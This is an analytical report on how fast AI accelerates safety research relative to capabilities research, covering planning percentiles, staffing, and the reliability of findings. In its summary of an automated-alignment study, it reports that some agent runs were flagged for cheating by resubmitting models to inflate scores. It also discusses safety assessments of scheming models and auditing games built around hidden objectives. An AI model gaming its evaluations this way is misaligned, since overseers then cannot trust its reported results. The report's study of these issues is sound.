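### Pace, staffing and safety arguments

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, thinks the company has already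 met it.

The threshold, as she describes it, does not include the speed of safety research. Neither does a measure that OpenAI has suggested for pacing AI development, as thezvi reports in *AI #197*. That measure is the perplexity of its base models, which shows how well they predict text. But the argument for slowing down does depend on the speed of safety research. Chan and Huamani report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up. A relative speedup of 1.5 would suggest that they are already catching up, which would weaken his argument, while a relative speedup of 1.05 would leave it almost as strong.

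An inflated speedup could also lead a company to employ too few safety researchers. Suppose a team of 12 produced enough safety research before it had AI tools, and its managers want the same output now. If they believe the speedup is 3, they will keep four people. If the true speedup is 2, they need six, and the four will produce a third less than the original 12. The mistake would be hard to notice, because fewer people would be left to test the findings. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who do less hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors.

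Researchers might also accept such a trade. OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. If output is proportional to headcount, a researcher who would give up at most 40% thinks the agents multiply output by 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. The survey covered OpenAI's researchers in general, and they probably didn't allow for findings that fail later.

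A developer may also rely on interpretability findings when it argues that a model is safe to use. Bowkis, Buhl and Pfau (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work. A forum summary of the paper describes the goal as a calibrated estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (roughly, not secretly working against its developers).

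The argument depends on particular findings, so the average speedup is the wrong number for this decision. If the argument needs five independent findings to be true and each has a 60% chance, the chance that all five are true is 8%. If each has a 90% chance, it is 59%. Publishing three times as many findings does not improve either probability.

Several methods that each support the same conclusion help more, but only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three methods each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it 0.8% of the time, but if they all miss the same models, the figure is 20%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-produced research to have more shared errors than human research because the agents have the same weights, data and training. They also think the remaining mistakes will be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch,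 since training and selection favour work that reviewers approve.

### Acting on a lower figure than the published one

Overestimating the safety speedup is probably worse than underestimating it, because it could lead a laboratory to release a dangerous model. Underestimating it might delay a useful model or lead the laboratory to pay researchers it doesn't need. The laboratory can allow for this difference by planning around a figure below its central estimate.

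Suppose overestimating costs three times as much as underestimating by the same amount. Let *p* be the probability that the true speedup is below the planning figure. Raising that figure slightly adds a cost of 3 with probability *p* and saves a cost of 1 with probability 1 − *p*. It is worth raising as long as 3*p* is less than 1 − *p*, which stops being true when *p* reaches one-quarter. The best planning figure is therefore the 25th percentile, the value that the true speedup has a 25% chance of falling below. In general,

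percentile to act on = cost of understating ÷ (cost of understating + cost of overstating).

The earlier example of a first release had a central estimate of 2.25 and an 80% interval from 1.4 to 3.1. If the uncertainty follows a normal curve, the planning figures are:

| Cost of overstating, relative to understating (invented) | Percentile | Speedup to act on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 2.25 |
| 2 | 33rd | 1.96 |
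| 3 | 25th | 1.80 |
| 9 | 10th | 1.40 |

The laboratory should apply the rule to the relative speedup when making decisions about pace. In the example with corrected speedups of 2 and 1.9, suppose the 25th percentile for safety is 1.6 and the 75th percentile for capabilities is 2.1. Dividing 1.6 by 2.1 gives 0.76, which is too pessimistic because both errors are unlikely to be that unfavourable at once. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetric in percentage terms, the 25th percentile of the ratio is about 0.82. Safety research is just keeping up at the central estimate of 1.05, but the laboratory should plan as if safety research were falling behind.

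The answer is the same if the laboratory must choose whether or not to assume that safety research is keeping up. If wrongly assuming so is three times as harmful as the opposite mistake, the laboratory should assume it only when the probability that safety is keeping up is above 75%. Here, the probability that the ratio is above 1 is about 56%, which is too low.

The factor of three is a judgement and should depend on the decision. It may be close to 1 when deciding whether to hire one more researcher and far above 3 when deciding whether to release a model. If the harm from an error grows faster than the size of the error, the planning figure should be lower still.

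The laboratory should publish the central estimate and its interval, and let each user choose a percentile. If it published only the already reduced figure of 1.80, a cautious reader might mistake it for the central estimate and subtract another 0.45. The reader would then act on 1.35, as if overstating the speedup were about ten times as harmful as understating it.

### The cost of discounting too much

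Heavily discounting unreplicated findings can lead a laboratory to give up tools that work. Suppose a researcher takes 40 hours to produce a finding and five more to test it, and 60% of findings hold up. Each sound finding takes 45 ÷ 0.6 = 75 hours of researchers' time. If agents produce the findings without using researchers' time, but testing still takes five hours and only 20% hold up, each sound finding takes 5 ÷ 0.2 = 25 hours. In this example, the agents triple the number of sound findings per hour of researchers' time, even though their findings are only a third as likely to hold up.

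This works only if somebody runs the tests and the tests are accurate. A commenter on a forum post of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests that running many agents in parallel could be worthwhile even if people trust each result less. The commenter also suggests building a better interface for separating the useful results from the rest, which seems essential if testing is the bottleneck.

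Researchers can also learn from failed findings. The failures on random networks, for example, gave the field an easy check for new feature labels. An agent's wrong idea may be useful too. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a post by an interpretability researcher, argues that if agents offer a strong researcher several ways to improve a training method, one of them might point to the underlying problem. These are reasons to give some failed findings partial credit, but only once someone has noticed that they failed.

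A stronger argument is that some safety work has measurable outcomes. If a training method is supposed to make a model lie less, researchers can measure how often the model lies before and after training. A discount based on claims about attention heads would be far too large for this kind of work.

### Fixes for ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* tests how well agents do when success is measurable. The paper, which Anthropic announced under the same title in August 2026, covers ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a way to train a small open model, and train it using about 30 minutes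 of computing time. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks.

A method's score is the share of the possible improvement it achieves. For example, raising a benchmark result from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. The program combines the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scores zero if it fails to improve even one of them. The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

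Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents, and the top-ranked method did better than the untrained model on all ten. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced the failure in conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool.

This report counts the claim that a method reduces a failure as a finding, and testing the method on the hidden benchmark replicates that finding with new data almost at once. Ten successes out of ten give a 95% interval for the survival rate of roughly 69% to 100%. Beating an untrained model is a fairly easy test, and the same team ran all the tests, but this is much better evidence than exists for most interpretability findings. It supports a light discount for this kind of work. But the choice of benchmarks matters a lot, because methods that the agents optimized on a single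 benchmark did not generalize.

The comparison with people is much weaker. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each, and then implemented the ideas for them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the ideas covered. But the researchers couldn't revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and reported the best. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by measurement noise, the highest score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Some agents seem to have exploited this noise, since 39 of the 1,601 runs were flagged for cheating, and 26 of those had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score.

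On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage to the model's other abilities. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea, including training and scoring. The agents are cheaper, at about $4 an hour (apparently without the cost of training the models) against the $150 that the researchers received. But these figures don't give a speedup, because the study did not measure how many working fixes people produce in a given time. Chen and colleagues also say they don't treat it as a direct comparison.

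The fixes probably made the models worse at following instructions, which the headline leaves out. Anthropic's announcement says that Claude found the fixes "without degrading capabilities", while the online version of the paper says that they "largely" preserved capability. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, so every method passed. But if the methods had no real effect, the chance of all ten scores falling would be only about 1 in 1,000. The ten results aren't fully independent, since they use the same 200 prompts and some of the same models, but the pattern still suggests a real loss.

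In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This suggests the approach may be useful for large commercial models, at least for failures that Petri can measure.

### How much safety research AI can do

Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at safely automating alignment research. He distinguishes work with a clear numerical score from normal empirical science and from conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. He is fairly optimistic about automating empirical research because people have a good record of evaluating it. Automated empirical researchers could then develop better ways to check conceptual work. He also expects companies to work hard on evaluation because they need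 it for capabilities research and other sciences, but their solutions might arrive too late.

Carlsmith includes the study of circuits among the work that automated researchers could greatly expand. Interpretability does allow repeated experiments, which supports his view. But given the reversals described earlier, its findings have probably held up less well than those of most normal science.

The more cautious authors mostly agree with him about measurable work. Bowkis and colleagues worry about "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They add that even correct findings can lead to an overconfident safety assessment if people combine them badly, a mistake that a survival rate would not reveal. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security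 Institute, asks whether alignment research can be automated as fast as capabilities research, since alignment may lack tasks where researchers can safely try something, see the outcome and adjust. For example, nobody can safely test whether a method restrains a dangerous model by releasing the model to see what happens.

Chen and colleagues share some of this concern despite their results. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because the training for each took half an hour. Harder failures might appear only after a model has worked for days, so alignment "may improve more slowly than capability", for which feedback is easier to get.

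*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* estimated that 6 to 12 months of better tools, without better models, could speed up its author's interpretability project by a factor of 3 to 5 compared with a year earlier. Two months later, the author cut this to 1.5 to 2 because the team had moved from toy models to real ones. Experiments that used to take less than an hour now took more than three, and the results were harder to interpret. Dividing each estimate by a capabilities speedup of 1.9 gives a ratio of 1.6 to 2.6 for the first and 0.8 to 1.05 for the second. The author still thinks the first estimate was right for the earlier work, which shows how much a speedup can depend on the stage of a project.

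One response is to make more safety work measurable. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) calls for more benchmarks of safety research and suggests tasks such as auditing games. In one version, one team hides an objective in a model and another tries to find it. Such games could test some interpretability methods within days, because the right answer is known. But frmsaul says that people would still have to choose which measures matter, and that it is hard to measure whether a technique will keep working on smarter models.

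Until such tests are common, a laboratory should calculate one speedup for safety work that can be scored quickly and reliably, and another for safety work that can't. Applying a single discount to both would make the first estimate too low and the second too high.

### Comparing safety teams with other teams

Companies could collect much of the missing evidence themselves. Chan and colleagues note that little data exists on whether AI raises safety teams' productivity as much as other teams', or on how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI. They propose 14 measures of AI's role in research, several of which relate to these gaps.

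The easiest measure is a regular staff survey that compares the productivity gains reported by safety teams with those reported by capabilities teams, such as the ones that train new models. The answers are subjective, as METR found at Anthropic, but if every team exaggerates by the same factor, dividing the safety gain by the capabilities gain cancels it. That is a big assumption, since safety researchers may wait longer to find out that a result was wrong. Controlled trials that give similar tasks to people with and without AI would be more reliable, but they are expensive and would need to include safety tasks. Chan and colleagues also want companies to report the number of researchers on each team, which would help separate the effect of AI from the effect of hiring.

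The most useful proposal for correcting a count of findings is to track defects in a random sample of AI-generated work. A company would record how people reviewed each item, whether anyone later found a defect, how serious it was and how long it took to find. The company could then calculate a failure rate and use the delays to estimate how many failures nobody has reported yet. Chan and colleagues consider this one of the more difficult measures. Researchers can disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and some defects come to light only long after publication.

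The proposal covers only AI-generated work, though, so a company that wants a survival ratio would also have to track a sample of older or unassisted findings in the same way, for both safety and capabilities research. Even then, the comparison could be inaccurate, because existing checks may catch human errors better than AI errors.

Companies may not want to publish defect rates that make their oversight look poor. Chan and colleagues suggest giving sensitive figures only to auditors or government officials. OpenAI wants laboratories to be legally required to report publicly on how AI is accelerating its own development. An auditor with access to the defect records could publish the relative speedup and its interval without revealing project details.
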